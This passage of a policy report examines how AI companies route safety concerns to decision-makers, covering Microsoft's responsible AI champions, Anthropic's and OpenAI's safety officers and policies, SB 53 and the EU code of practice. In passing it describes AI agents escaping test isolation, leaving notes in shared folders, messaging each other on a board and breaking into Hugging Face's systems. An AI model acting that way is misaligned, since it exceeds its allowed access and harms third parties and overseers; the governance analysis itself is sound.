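Large internet companies use an error budget, which is a limit set in advance on how much a service may fail. If a company promises that a website will work 99.9% of the time, the site can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, engineers can hold back new features until the site is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule them, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a review afterwards. An AI company could similarly agree that a test stops after one unexplained breach of its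 isolation, and that any executive who restarts it early must sign a written explanation and attend a review.

Misaligned behaviour is much harder to measure than downtime. An error budget also accepts some failure as normal, which would make little sense for agents breaking into other companies' systems. Internet companies also have a commercial reason to keep to their error budgets, since customers leave unreliable services. Kroll and colleagues doubt that companies will bind themselves in this way when safety conflicts with their long-term interests as well as their short-term ones. They argue that regulation has to impose the commitment in those cases.

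## Part-time champions in product teams

Microsoft has had part-time responsible AI champions in its product teams since 2020. Their job is close to an escalation role, though they don't appear to have stop authority. Champions depend on colleagues to mention problems and on managers to act on them. People who did similar work at technology companies in the early 2020s told interviewers that colleagues were mostly friendly but managers rarely wanted to delay a launch.

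### Five duties, one of them escalation

*How global tech companies can champion ethical AI* (O'Brien, Sweetman and colleagues, 2020) lists five duties for a champion at Microsoft, where all four authors worked. A champion raises awareness of responsible AI, helps teams follow the company's prescribed practices, advises leaders on benefits and unintended harms, identifies and escalates questions and sensitive uses, and recruits other enthusiasts.

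Four of these duties make the champion a teacher and advocate. That may help with escalation, because an engineer who has already asked the champion a routine question will probably find it easier to raise an awkward one. But a champion could fulfil most of the job description without ever escalating anything.

The role varies by team. In an engineering team, the champion might be a data scientist who can follow the technical discussion and knows enough social science to think about a product's effects on people. In a sales team, the champion checks prospective customers' requests for sensitive uses. A sales champion can object before anyone has built anything, so turning down a request may lose a contract but doesn't waste months of a colleague's work.

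O'Brien and colleagues called a champions programme "pivotal to the success of any governance effort" in the same year that Microsoft launched its own, so they can't have had much evidence for the claim.

### The chain above the champion

Microsoft describes the levels above a champion in an undated account of how its IT division reviews AI projects. The company added the three middle levels after the launch, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

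| Level | Main job |
|---|---|
| Champion | Advises teams that build AI and reviews their impact assessments |
| Lead champion, or several co-leads | Directs the champions in one organisation |
| Division lead | Runs the programme in a division and keeps its executive informed |
| Corporate vice president | Answers for the division's compliance and sits on the council |
| Responsible AI Council | Oversees the whole programme, under Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer |

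Naming an executive for each division was a useful addition because it gives champions someone who is accountable for the result. But a warning that went through every level would be passed on four times before it reached the council. If each handover preserved 90% of the detail, about two-thirds would reach the council. The council also meets quarterly, so a concern that had to wait for a meeting would wait more than six weeks on average.

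The chain therefore seems better suited to overseeing the programme than to carrying urgent warnings. Microsoft calls its arrangement hub-and-spoke, meaning it combines central control with people in the divisions who carry out the policies. A champion can take a difficult case to the central experts without going through every level.

### What champions review

In the IT division, an engineering team must register a new AI system while still designing it. The team describes the project in an internal workflow tool and names the champion who should review it. Depending on its answers, the team may have to meet extra requirements, for example if it plans to release the system outside the company. Before release, the team supplies much more detail, including the data the system will use, the harms it might cause and what the team has done about them. Specialists in security, privacy and responsible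 AI join the review if the system uses generative AI or has a sensitive use.

The division had more than 80 AI projects under way when Microsoft wrote its account. Some were modest, such as an agent that reports burnt-out lights and another that tells employees which campus restaurant is serving teriyaki.

Registration brings the champion in before the team has finished building, without relying on anyone to remember to ask. But at registration the team can only describe what it intends the system to do. In the example of the model that left a note in a shared folder, the note appeared during a test, and nobody would have predicted it at the design stage. The champion would still have needed an engineer to mention the note.

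In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes champions as people who provide expertise and help apply its rules day to day. They sound more like reviewers in an established process than the "evangelists" of 2020. The company also introduced training paths for different roles in 2026, and over the preceding year it updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

Microsoft has put more effort into supporting employees who build custom AI systems for customers. These employees referred roughly 135 sensitive use cases to the experts in the year to June 2026, about 30% of the 450 submitted. The figures don't show how many of these employees were champions, or how many of the cases would have gone wrong without a review.

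### The model from software security

Microsoft borrowed the idea from its own champions for security, open source and other subjects. A security champion is typically a developer who answers colleagues' basic security questions, reviews risky code changes, and calls in the security team when a problem is too difficult. Microsoft's leadership also strongly backed security. A 2002 memo from Bill Gates led to changes that became the company's standard process for developing secure software.

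*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reviews earlier research on such roles. Privacy and security champions tried new practices in their own teams, and security staff built code-testing tools, hoping engineers would adopt them if they were easy to use. They achieved some small changes but, with little formal power, struggled to alter how product teams made decisions.

Security champions have an advantage in arguments because they can often demonstrate a flaw by breaking into the system. The AI ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had a harder time because many product leaders regarded the harms the staff described as hypothetical. Unauthorised behaviour by AI agents falls in between, since a log can prove that an agent reached a forbidden network, but people may still disagree about whether this matters.

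A shared severity scale would help with those disagreements. Microsoft has one for common AI security flaws and harmful content, modelled on the ratings security teams use for software bugs. It should help a champion with familiar problems, though probably less with behaviour nobody has seen before.

Privacy offers a less encouraging precedent. Ahlawat and colleagues summarise a book by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that technology companies hired privacy staff and produced extensive documentation but limited the staff's involvement in product design. The companies could show that they had followed a procedure, but users got weak protection. A champions programme could end up the same way if managers judge it by the number of completed forms.

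### When a concern threatens a launch

Two interview studies provide the best accounts of what happens when ethics staff get in the way of a launch. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on the lead author's interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people from eight companies between February and July 2023.

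Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026 and should be read as history. They also mostly cover specialists who approached product teams from outside. A champion already belongs to the team, so they don't have to gain access to it. But objecting could be harder for a champion, because the launch they want to delay is their own manager's.

Product teams usually welcomed ethics staff in principle. One interviewee said nobody had been hostile, but that teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Senior managers set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article about the study, ethics staff sometimes asked for a delay to make a fix, and the manager in charge refused.

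Other managers never asked for advice. A director whom Ali and colleagues call Siva said he hadn't needed to consult his company's fairness team and that such issues rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed", although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. A champion in Siva's department might at least have known about the projects, but would have had to persuade him that there was anything to find.

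A formal process didn't guarantee influence either. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining a major product three months before release and being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, although it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere. Some interviewees also said staff had known before release about problems that later dominated the news.

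Managers sometimes demanded evidence that was nearly impossible to get. A doctoral student working as an intern had to show that a platform would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship, and the company's data systems weren't built to produce it. NASA's engineers faced much the same demand when they asked for pictures of the space shuttle Columbia.

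One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had more success by avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offering to help teams make a better product. Others got results during a public crisis, when companies briefly gave ethics staff more control. Legal arguments seem to have been the most effective. An interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer citing a regulation could overcome any amount of disagreement among executives.

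These approaches leave out problems that don't break a law, embarrass the company or annoy customers. A fairness specialist said there was "virtually no way" to get work approved if it hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near future. An odd message between agents in a test could easily be one of these problems. The legal argument is probably stronger now that California and the EU have rules for large AI developers, but somebody still has to connect the odd message to a rule.

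Some evidence suggests that the pressure to launch persists. OpenAI's executives gave a similar answer to the two employees who emailed them about monitoring before the Hugging Face incident. This is one exchange at one company, but it is consistent with the interviews from three years earlier.

### What objecting can cost

An employee who delays a launch may face personal consequences. Ali and colleagues found that companies tended to judge employees on launches and measures such as revenue or monthly users, so time spent on an ethical concern did little to help them get promoted and could hurt their chances. One interviewee, called Dave in the paper, had started the AI ethics work at his company and then left. He expected to be the person who found a serious problem just before a launch, and thought he would have to become a whistleblower without any protection. He said people in his position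 often weren't senior enough to be making such decisions.

Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were also often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. A company that asks for volunteers could therefore leave the riskiest conversations to the employees with the least protection.

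These accounts mostly describe perceived risks, and the study can't show how often objectors lost a promotion or a job. Former employees with bad experiences may have been especially keen to talk, but some people with the worst experiences may have signed agreements that kept them quiet.

Fear can affect what people say well before anyone threatens their job. For *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) recruited 16 people in four existing teams, three at companies and one a group of activists. Each team played a card game for 90 minutes, pairing a technology with an unexpected user or event, such as autonomous food delivery with locusts, and discussing what could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed the players about how the game compared with discussions at work.

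Several employees felt freer in the game because their boss wasn't there and nothing they said would affect their pay. One woman's colleagues had told her that she was "too negative at work", so she had begun to disagree only about the subjects she felt most strongly about. Her manager would hear fewer false alarms from her, but would also miss the early, uncertain concerns that an escalation role is supposed to collect.

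A manager's presence didn't silence everyone. One team played with its manager, and its members said they hadn't held back. They had worked together in a formal ethics team, where raising problems was their job, so they may not be typical.

The study also offers some support for the worry that naming one person gives everyone else an excuse. One participant said ethical questions weren't his job because a committee and a member of his team dealt with them. Others on his team disliked this division. Ali and colleagues similarly found product teams that treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all the work, even though the teams were the ones who understood the model.

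### Making an objection part of the job

A checklist can make an objection less personal. Widder and colleagues describe earlier research by Madaio and colleagues, who found that some workers feared that pushing for fairness would hurt their careers or get them "labeled a troublemaker." A checklist could help these workers by making their questions a normal part of the process. An engineer can say "we haven't answered question six" without accusing anyone of being careless.

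Widder and colleagues worry about the opposite effect, that concerns missing from the list will seem off-limits. One participant enjoyed thinking about the dystopian futures in science fiction but wouldn't raise them in an ethical impact assessment. Another said that her company's internal tools led to narrower questions than the game did. A list probably makes it easier to raise the problems on it and harder to raise others, so it has the same weakness as a fixed trigger. A company could reduce the harm by ending the list with an open question, such as whether the team has seen anything it can't explain.

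### Choosing a champion

Microsoft's IT division relied mostly on enthusiasm, recruiting early adopters as champions and training them. This approach agrees with the research on voluntary commitments, but volunteers tend to come from teams that already care. The interviewees in both studies found it easiest to work with product teams that had a personal interest in the subject, and Siva's department would probably not have produced many volunteers. A company could require every team to have a champion while allowing any individual to decline.

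How senior a champion should be is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues thought seniority mattered less than passion and commitment, but gave no evidence. The later interviews suggest it matters quite a lot. One of Widder and colleagues' participants, who wasn't an engineer, said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she would wonder whether she was the one mistaken. A very senior colleague at the same company said he would talk about anything. The best choice may be an experienced engineer who isn't responsible for the release date, as people who are too senior often are.

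A champion also needs enough technical knowledge for engineers to take them seriously. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who worked on or taught the safety of complex systems. One described engineers who kept details from safety staff because they didn't consider the staff "technical enough". Another said a designer missed discussions of hazards because he didn't have "AI" in his job title. On a team that tests agents, the champion should at least be able to read the logs without help. Eight exploratory interviews are weak evidence for this, but a champion who can't read the logs probably couldn't judge a strange entry.

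### Hours, training and cover

None of the studies measured how much time a champion needs. A champion who spent five minutes a week with each of eight colleagues, and another two hours writing up concerns and following them up, would use two hours and 40 minutes, or about 7% of a 40-hour week. At that rate, forty champions would together use less time than three full-time employees work.

The hours a champion spends on the role have to come out of their other work. Some of the engineers and researchers Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed built relationships with product teams outside their formal duties because their teams had too few people to do it. This extra work may not continue through a busy release, when a company most needs someone paying attention.

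Companies can also use volunteers as a cheap substitute for specialists. One interviewee's company laid off a senior employee who worked full-time on AI ethics, then informally asked the interviewee to continue some of the work as a volunteer. Without specialists, champions have nobody to escalate difficult cases to. A company that cuts its central team but keeps its champions may still appear to have a programme.

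Microsoft trains its champions and many other employees. It reported that 99% of its staff had completed a company-wide ethics course that included responsible AI, and it now says that nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers have received training in the subject. More than 3,000 engineers attended its workshops on the ways agents can go wrong. These figures measure only attendance, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a test of whether trained champions recognise more problems than untrained ones.

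There is even less evidence for arranging cover when a champion is away. An organisation within Microsoft can have several lead champions, which helps if one is absent, but the company's descriptions don't mention deputies for ordinary champions. The case for a deputy rests on common sense and the practice of having enough fire wardens for every shift.

The evidence on rotation is indirect. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. The intern who was looking for proof of harm had three bosses in three months and couldn't learn what earlier teams had tried. Changing champions every few months would probably do similar damage. But a champion who stays for many years may get used to the team's habits and stop questioning them. A term of about two years, with the deputy then taking over, would be a reasonable compromise, though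 nobody seems to have tested it.

### Who writes the appraisal

A champion who delays the team manager's launch risks a poor appraisal if that manager writes all of it. The interviews support giving at least part of the appraisal to someone else, because people repeatedly connected their silence to pay, promotion or the boss's presence. They don't show that a different appraiser, such as an outside safety group, would solve the problem, and colleagues would still remember who delayed the release.

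Ahlawat and colleagues describe a different approach, in which ethics teams assigned contacts to product teams and agreed on shared performance targets with them. This gives the manager a reason to want the champion to succeed, but only if the targets measure something useful. Targets based on the number of escalations would encourage trivial reports if they rewarded more of them, or silence if they rewarded fewer. It would be safer to assess whether the champion recorded concerns clearly, passed them on promptly and told colleagues what happened.

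A participant in Martelaro and colleagues' study had worked at a company that gave employees a bonus if they reported a possible failure and it later occurred. The problem with this scheme is that it pays nothing when the company acts on a report and prevents the failure. With a $5,000 bonus and a hazard that has a 20% chance of causing a failure, an employee would earn $1,000 on average if the company ignored the report, but only $100 if it cut the risk by 90%.

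Interviewees in a Stanford HAI article suggested "ethics champion" bonuses for teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. That is a better incentive because it rewards prevention. The bonus would also go to the whole team, so the champion's colleagues would have less reason to resent the interruption. The article gives no example of a company that has tried it.

### Whether a nearby adviser catches problems sooner

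Companies with champions can reply that the interviews mostly describe the problem champions were meant to solve. A distant reviewer learns about a product late and asks for changes when the team is rushing to finish. An adviser in the team can raise the same problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. Microsoft claims that its teams see the review as extra help in spotting problems, and that the review prevents delayed releases and product withdrawals.

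The interviews partly support this. Ali and colleagues' participants had good experiences when product teams consulted them at the concept stage, because their suggestions could still shape the design. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said that teams usually thought about responsible AI only at the very end, so he focused on fixes that were still possible. Another had trouble planning because product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret, though someone who worked in the team would usually know them.

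Champions may well improve the flow of information about problems without making product teams more likely to fix them. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over what product teams did next. One team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to test product changes, but couldn't make anyone act on the results.

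Microsoft's claim about fewer delays comes from the people who run the programme, and they give no figures for it. The company has published how many reviews it carries out, including nearly 2,500 for generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, but these counts don't measure whether champions catch serious problems or approve everything they review. It doesn't appear to have published how many champions it has, how many hours they get for the role, how many serious problems they found before anyone else did, or how often their concerns changed a launch.

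## Named safety officers at frontier AI companies

Microsoft's champions work inside product teams, but most of the safety positions that leading AI developers describe publicly are company-wide. Anthropic has an officer in charge of its safety policy, and OpenAI has a group that advises its leaders on dangerous capabilities. Neither company appears to have promised a designated person in each team, and neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice requires one. The senior positions still matter to an engineer who notices something odd in a log, because a serious concern would have to reach one of them before the company made any large change.

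### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its safety policy, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the job in October 2024. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, the officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, makes sure it has enough resources, approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, and handles reports that the company has broken its own rules. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Anthropic's (2026) summaries of the three versions between 3.0 and 3.4 mention no change to these duties.

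Anthropic's safety officer and chief executive together approve the company's risk reports, which assess how dangerous its models are, and make the final decision on whether to go ahead with a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects some of the directors, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway. The officer has far more power than an escalation role needs and, in the terms used for other safety jobs, is closer to a risk owner than to a role holder.

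Combining these duties means an officer who approved a release may later receive a report that it broke the policy. Anthropic therefore gives staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Staff can report anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update that includes unsubstantiated reports, and it hears immediately about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

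All of this is for suspected breaches of the policy, which tend to be things an employee can check against a text. When Anthropic reviewed its own record in October 2024, for example, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. But an engineer who finds a model's note in a shared folder may not know which commitment the note breaks, if any. The reporting policy that Anthropic published in March 2026 may help, since it lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which is much easier than filing an accusation. The engineer still has to suspect a violation before thinking to ask.

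Anthropic also shares its full risk reports with staff who have ordinary security clearance. If a report describes a test environment as sealed and an engineer has a log showing that it wasn't, the engineer can see that the company's leaders have the wrong information. OpenAI's late May team had no obvious way to discover that about its own leaders. Sharing the reports only helps if engineers read them, and a person hired to watch for problems is more likely to do that than a colleague with a deadline.

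About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. A concern that was judged badly would therefore pass the review if the company had followed the right steps.

### OpenAI's advisory group and its reporting line

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 to study whether models could contribute to catastrophes. The team's first framework followed that December and set up the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The group, whose members come from several parts of the company, judges how serious a risk is and whether the safeguards are enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group makes recommendations that the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process. In an update for the Paris AI summit,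 OpenAI (2025) said this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

The advisory group can advise, and the board committee has something close to a veto over releases. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and nobody had asked the committee to approve anything.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, is less specific about people. Its section on responsibility assigns compliance to two legal entities, one in the United States and one in Ireland. The head of preparedness appears only in a list of people who may propose changes to the document. The framework lists "employee escalation" as one of the ways OpenAI may learn of a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring, user feedback and the press. An internal plan then governs how staff rate the incident and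 whom they notify. The framework doesn't name a person in each team to escalate incidents.

In its separate Raising Concerns Policy of January, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they will usually do best to discuss AI safety concerns in the ordinary course of work, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use its anonymous reporting line. The policy covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and defines a safety concern broadly enough to include almost any worry about a model's behaviour.

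OpenAI treats these concerns quite differently from reports of misconduct such as fraud or harassment:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Did someone break a law or a company policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Who handles it | Usually an investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
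| First reply | OpenAI aims for two business days | No stated time |
| Later update | Normally within 30 days | When the review ends |

An employee who reports a colleague for expense misconduct therefore gets firmer deadlines than one who reports a model escaping its test environment. This makes some sense, because misconduct is a question of fact, while people can reasonably disagree about a safety concern. But a month's delay in handling a safety concern could be dangerous.

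Compliance also asks a rather narrow question, which is whether suitable people are making the decision with suitable involvement from others. If they are, it can take no further action. It can also take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. This test might have been of little help to the two employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring, because the executives clearly had the authority to decide and had already done so. The best result would have been for Compliance to take the question to the board.

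Under the policy, OpenAI expects managers in every team to take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly. In effect, the manager already fills the escalation role in each team. This is better than having nobody, but the concern would often disrupt the manager's own schedule.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have tended to describe committees and categories of risk. Under its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind sent its plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Meta's framework of the same month left the decision to release a model to a leadership team whose members it didn't name. In August 2025 xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, said it had designated risk owners to reduce the risks it had identified.

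Of these, xAI's arrangement comes closest to assigning each duty to a named person. However, it assigns an owner to each type of risk rather than to each team, so an engineer would have to decide whether an odd message was about hacking or loss of control before knowing whom to tell. All three descriptions date from 2025, and the companies may have reorganised since.

### Scoring twelve companies' frameworks

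The most thorough comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025). It scores the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the reasons for the score and a suggested improvement.

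Total scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for risk governance was 20%. This category covers decision-making, challenge from advisers, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, 55 points above the median. The gap for the other parts of risk management was between 22 and 33 points. Governance is probably the easiest part to improve, because somebody in the industry has already written down most of what the others lack, and naming an officer doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

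Few of the twelve companies assessed had an executive risk officer, and the median score for having one was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related position without much detail. OpenAI's head of preparedness evidently didn't count as an executive risk officer. Seven of the companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who would check that people follow the framework. Many frameworks also left it unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it, so an outsider couldn't tell who would ultimately receive a serious concern.

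Most companies scored near zero on commitments to discover risks they hadn't already thought of, a result outside governance but at least as relevant to escalation. Their frameworks concentrate on familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking, and don't describe a process for noticing anything else. Having a role holder collect engineers' reports of anything unusual would be one such process, and would take few resources.

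The scores have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues point out. The scores measured whether a commitment was present more than whether it was any good, and another scorer might have judged the same sentence differently. The criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and two of its leading authors, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, also worked on the assessment. A high score therefore means a company agrees with one organisation's view of good risk management. That view is well grounded in older industries, but it isn't neutral. The scores are also a year old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published major new documents since.

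The largest limit of scoring companies by their frameworks is that a framework may not describe what people do. In May 2026, OpenAI's governance framework listed employee escalation as a way to detect incidents. Late that month, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board, and the news apparently did not reach anyone outside the team. A scorer reading the framework would reasonably have given OpenAI some credit for listing escalation. A score can also be too low, because a company might describe a good practice, such as Microsoft's champions, mainly in other documents.

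The scores are best read as a measure of what each company has let outsiders hold it to, and they are still useful for that. A journalist or regulator can ask what a safety officer knew if the framework names one, but has little to ask if the framework commits the company only to act "as appropriate".

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. Dent (2026), among others, relayed the story in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.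 The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, senior people are in charge of separate subjects. The accounts differ over whether those people still make up a team, and an outsider can't settle that from an organisation chart. It would help to know whether the subject leaders keep a common list of risks, whether they meet, and whether any staff work across all the subjects, but OpenAI hasn't published this. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness for about five months, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

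Events in August offer some evidence that spreading the work out didn't stop OpenAI from acting on a risk. After the reported break-up, the company found that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many related projects until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached that level. Nobody outside the company knows who decided to slow down.

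Astra, however, was the kind of problem that suits this arrangement. OpenAI already tracked hacking ability, with a written threshold and a leader who understood the tests. No leader is as clearly responsible for messages between agents. The leader for cybersecurity might see a test working as intended, and the leader for self-improvement might see nothing relevant. Someone whose job covers every subject would be more likely to put the two views together. If OpenAI's account is right, that person is now Jain, who presumably has many other duties.

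The case for a central team also has a problem, because OpenAI had one in May and June. The Preparedness team existed when employees saw the message board and when responders let the hacking test continue, but there is no public sign that it learned of either event. The team studied whether models had dangerous capabilities, so perhaps nobody thought to tell it about a strange use of a software store. Centralising the work wouldn't have helped without a way for engineers to report to the central team, and distributing the work doesn't create one either.

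A central team is easier to hold to account because, as The Next Web argues, people can ask a named team afterwards why it didn't act. Frequent reorganisation also makes people forget where to send concerns. By The Next Web's count, this was the third safety structure OpenAI had dismantled, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. An escalation route should probably lead to a position that must always be filled, with an address that stays the same when the organisation changes.

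OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the formal positions may change again. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argues that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation for each run would be a natural place to name the person who receives concerns about it. That person would be much closer to the engineers than a company-wide officer is.

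### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its special whistleblower protections apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company.

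Under this definition, an ordinary engineer who notices something in a log may not be a covered employee, because assessing risk isn't part of their job, but a role holder probably would be. Naming one in each team could therefore extend the law's protection to more people, although the engineer who first mentions the problem might still have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, so it may not cover an engineer who reports something strange but legal, such as an odd note in a shared folder.

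Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it doesn't have to share a report, or the response to it, with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

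A monthly update is better than none, and it is stricter than anything OpenAI's January policy promises in its main section on safety concerns. The quarterly rule is slow compared with what agents can do. About 46 days passed between the late May sighting at OpenAI and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. If directors see reports every 91 days, there is about an even chance that a meeting falls within any given 46-day period. The quarterly rule is better suited to overseeing the reporting system than to responding to any single warning.

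SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it isn't clear what would count as a violation. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A company that promised a trained role holder in every team, rather than just "appropriate governance", would take on a legal risk whenever one of them resigned. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking every large developer for the same commitments.

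Where the law doesn't protect them, employees depend on the company's promises. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, warns that internal policies usually don't create enforceable rights, since most American employers can dismiss people at will. It also cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. The figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, because if nearly all whistleblowers go to their own management first, they will make up nearly all the cases even if the risks are equal. But it does show that people who use the official channel can still face retaliation, including an engineer who reports a doubtful log.

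### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code covers responsibilities at more levels of a company than SB 53 does. Signatories agree to define who oversees the most serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. They divide these responsibilities among the board, the executives and the relevant operational teams.

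The code describes one arrangement that would satisfy it. Executives in charge of research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates, and pass parts of that responsibility to the managers below them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and must not be in charge of research or products. Campos and colleagues recommend this same separation between advisers and decision-makers.

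This arrangement assigns responsibility for individual research areas and products to managers who own risks. A company could comply fully without giving any engineer a colleague to approach. OpenAI's public framework only summarizes what the company prepared for the code, so it doesn't show how far down its hierarchy OpenAI has applied the arrangement.

The code's passage on risk culture is closer to the purpose of an escalation role. It lists signs of a healthy culture, such as staff being able to challenge decisions about risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and reporting channels that people use and that lead to action. Another is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. The company can choose how to bring this about. A role holder in each team would be a sensible way, and a well-run hotline might be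 too.

Voluntary US guidance is similar. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) builds on a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It asks developers to document roles and lines of communication about AI risk so that they are clear to individuals and teams throughout the organisation. Much of the problem would disappear if every engineer knew whom to tell, but a developer could meet the wording by posting a diagram on an internal website, even if nobody looked at it.

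### The White House deadline

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

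The commitment is to a safety team at each company, not a person in each of its teams. It is unclear how much will change by the end of December, because most of these companies already have people they could call an internal safety team. OpenAI, for example, could plausibly name Jain and the leaders who report to her. The standards are due a month after the teams, so a company may have to reorganise its team soon after announcing it.

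Outside evaluators may end up working closer to the engineers than the new safety teams do. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. He adds that the accord advocated similar steps for the industry. An evaluator with that access could read the same logs as the team and wouldn't depend on the team's manager for a promotion. But engineers may be wary of sharing a vague suspicion with an outsider who might publish it, and a few evaluators can't sit with every team.

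The January standards could still provide for a named contact in each team. This would be a small addition to a document about internal controls and would give the new safety teams someone to call.

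## Testing whether the role works

A company that appoints a role holder in every team still has to check whether problems reach someone with authority sooner. The closest large-scale precedent is the network of Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in England's National Health Service (NHS). Its nine years of figures show how hard it is to judge such a role by the number of reports it receives.

### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

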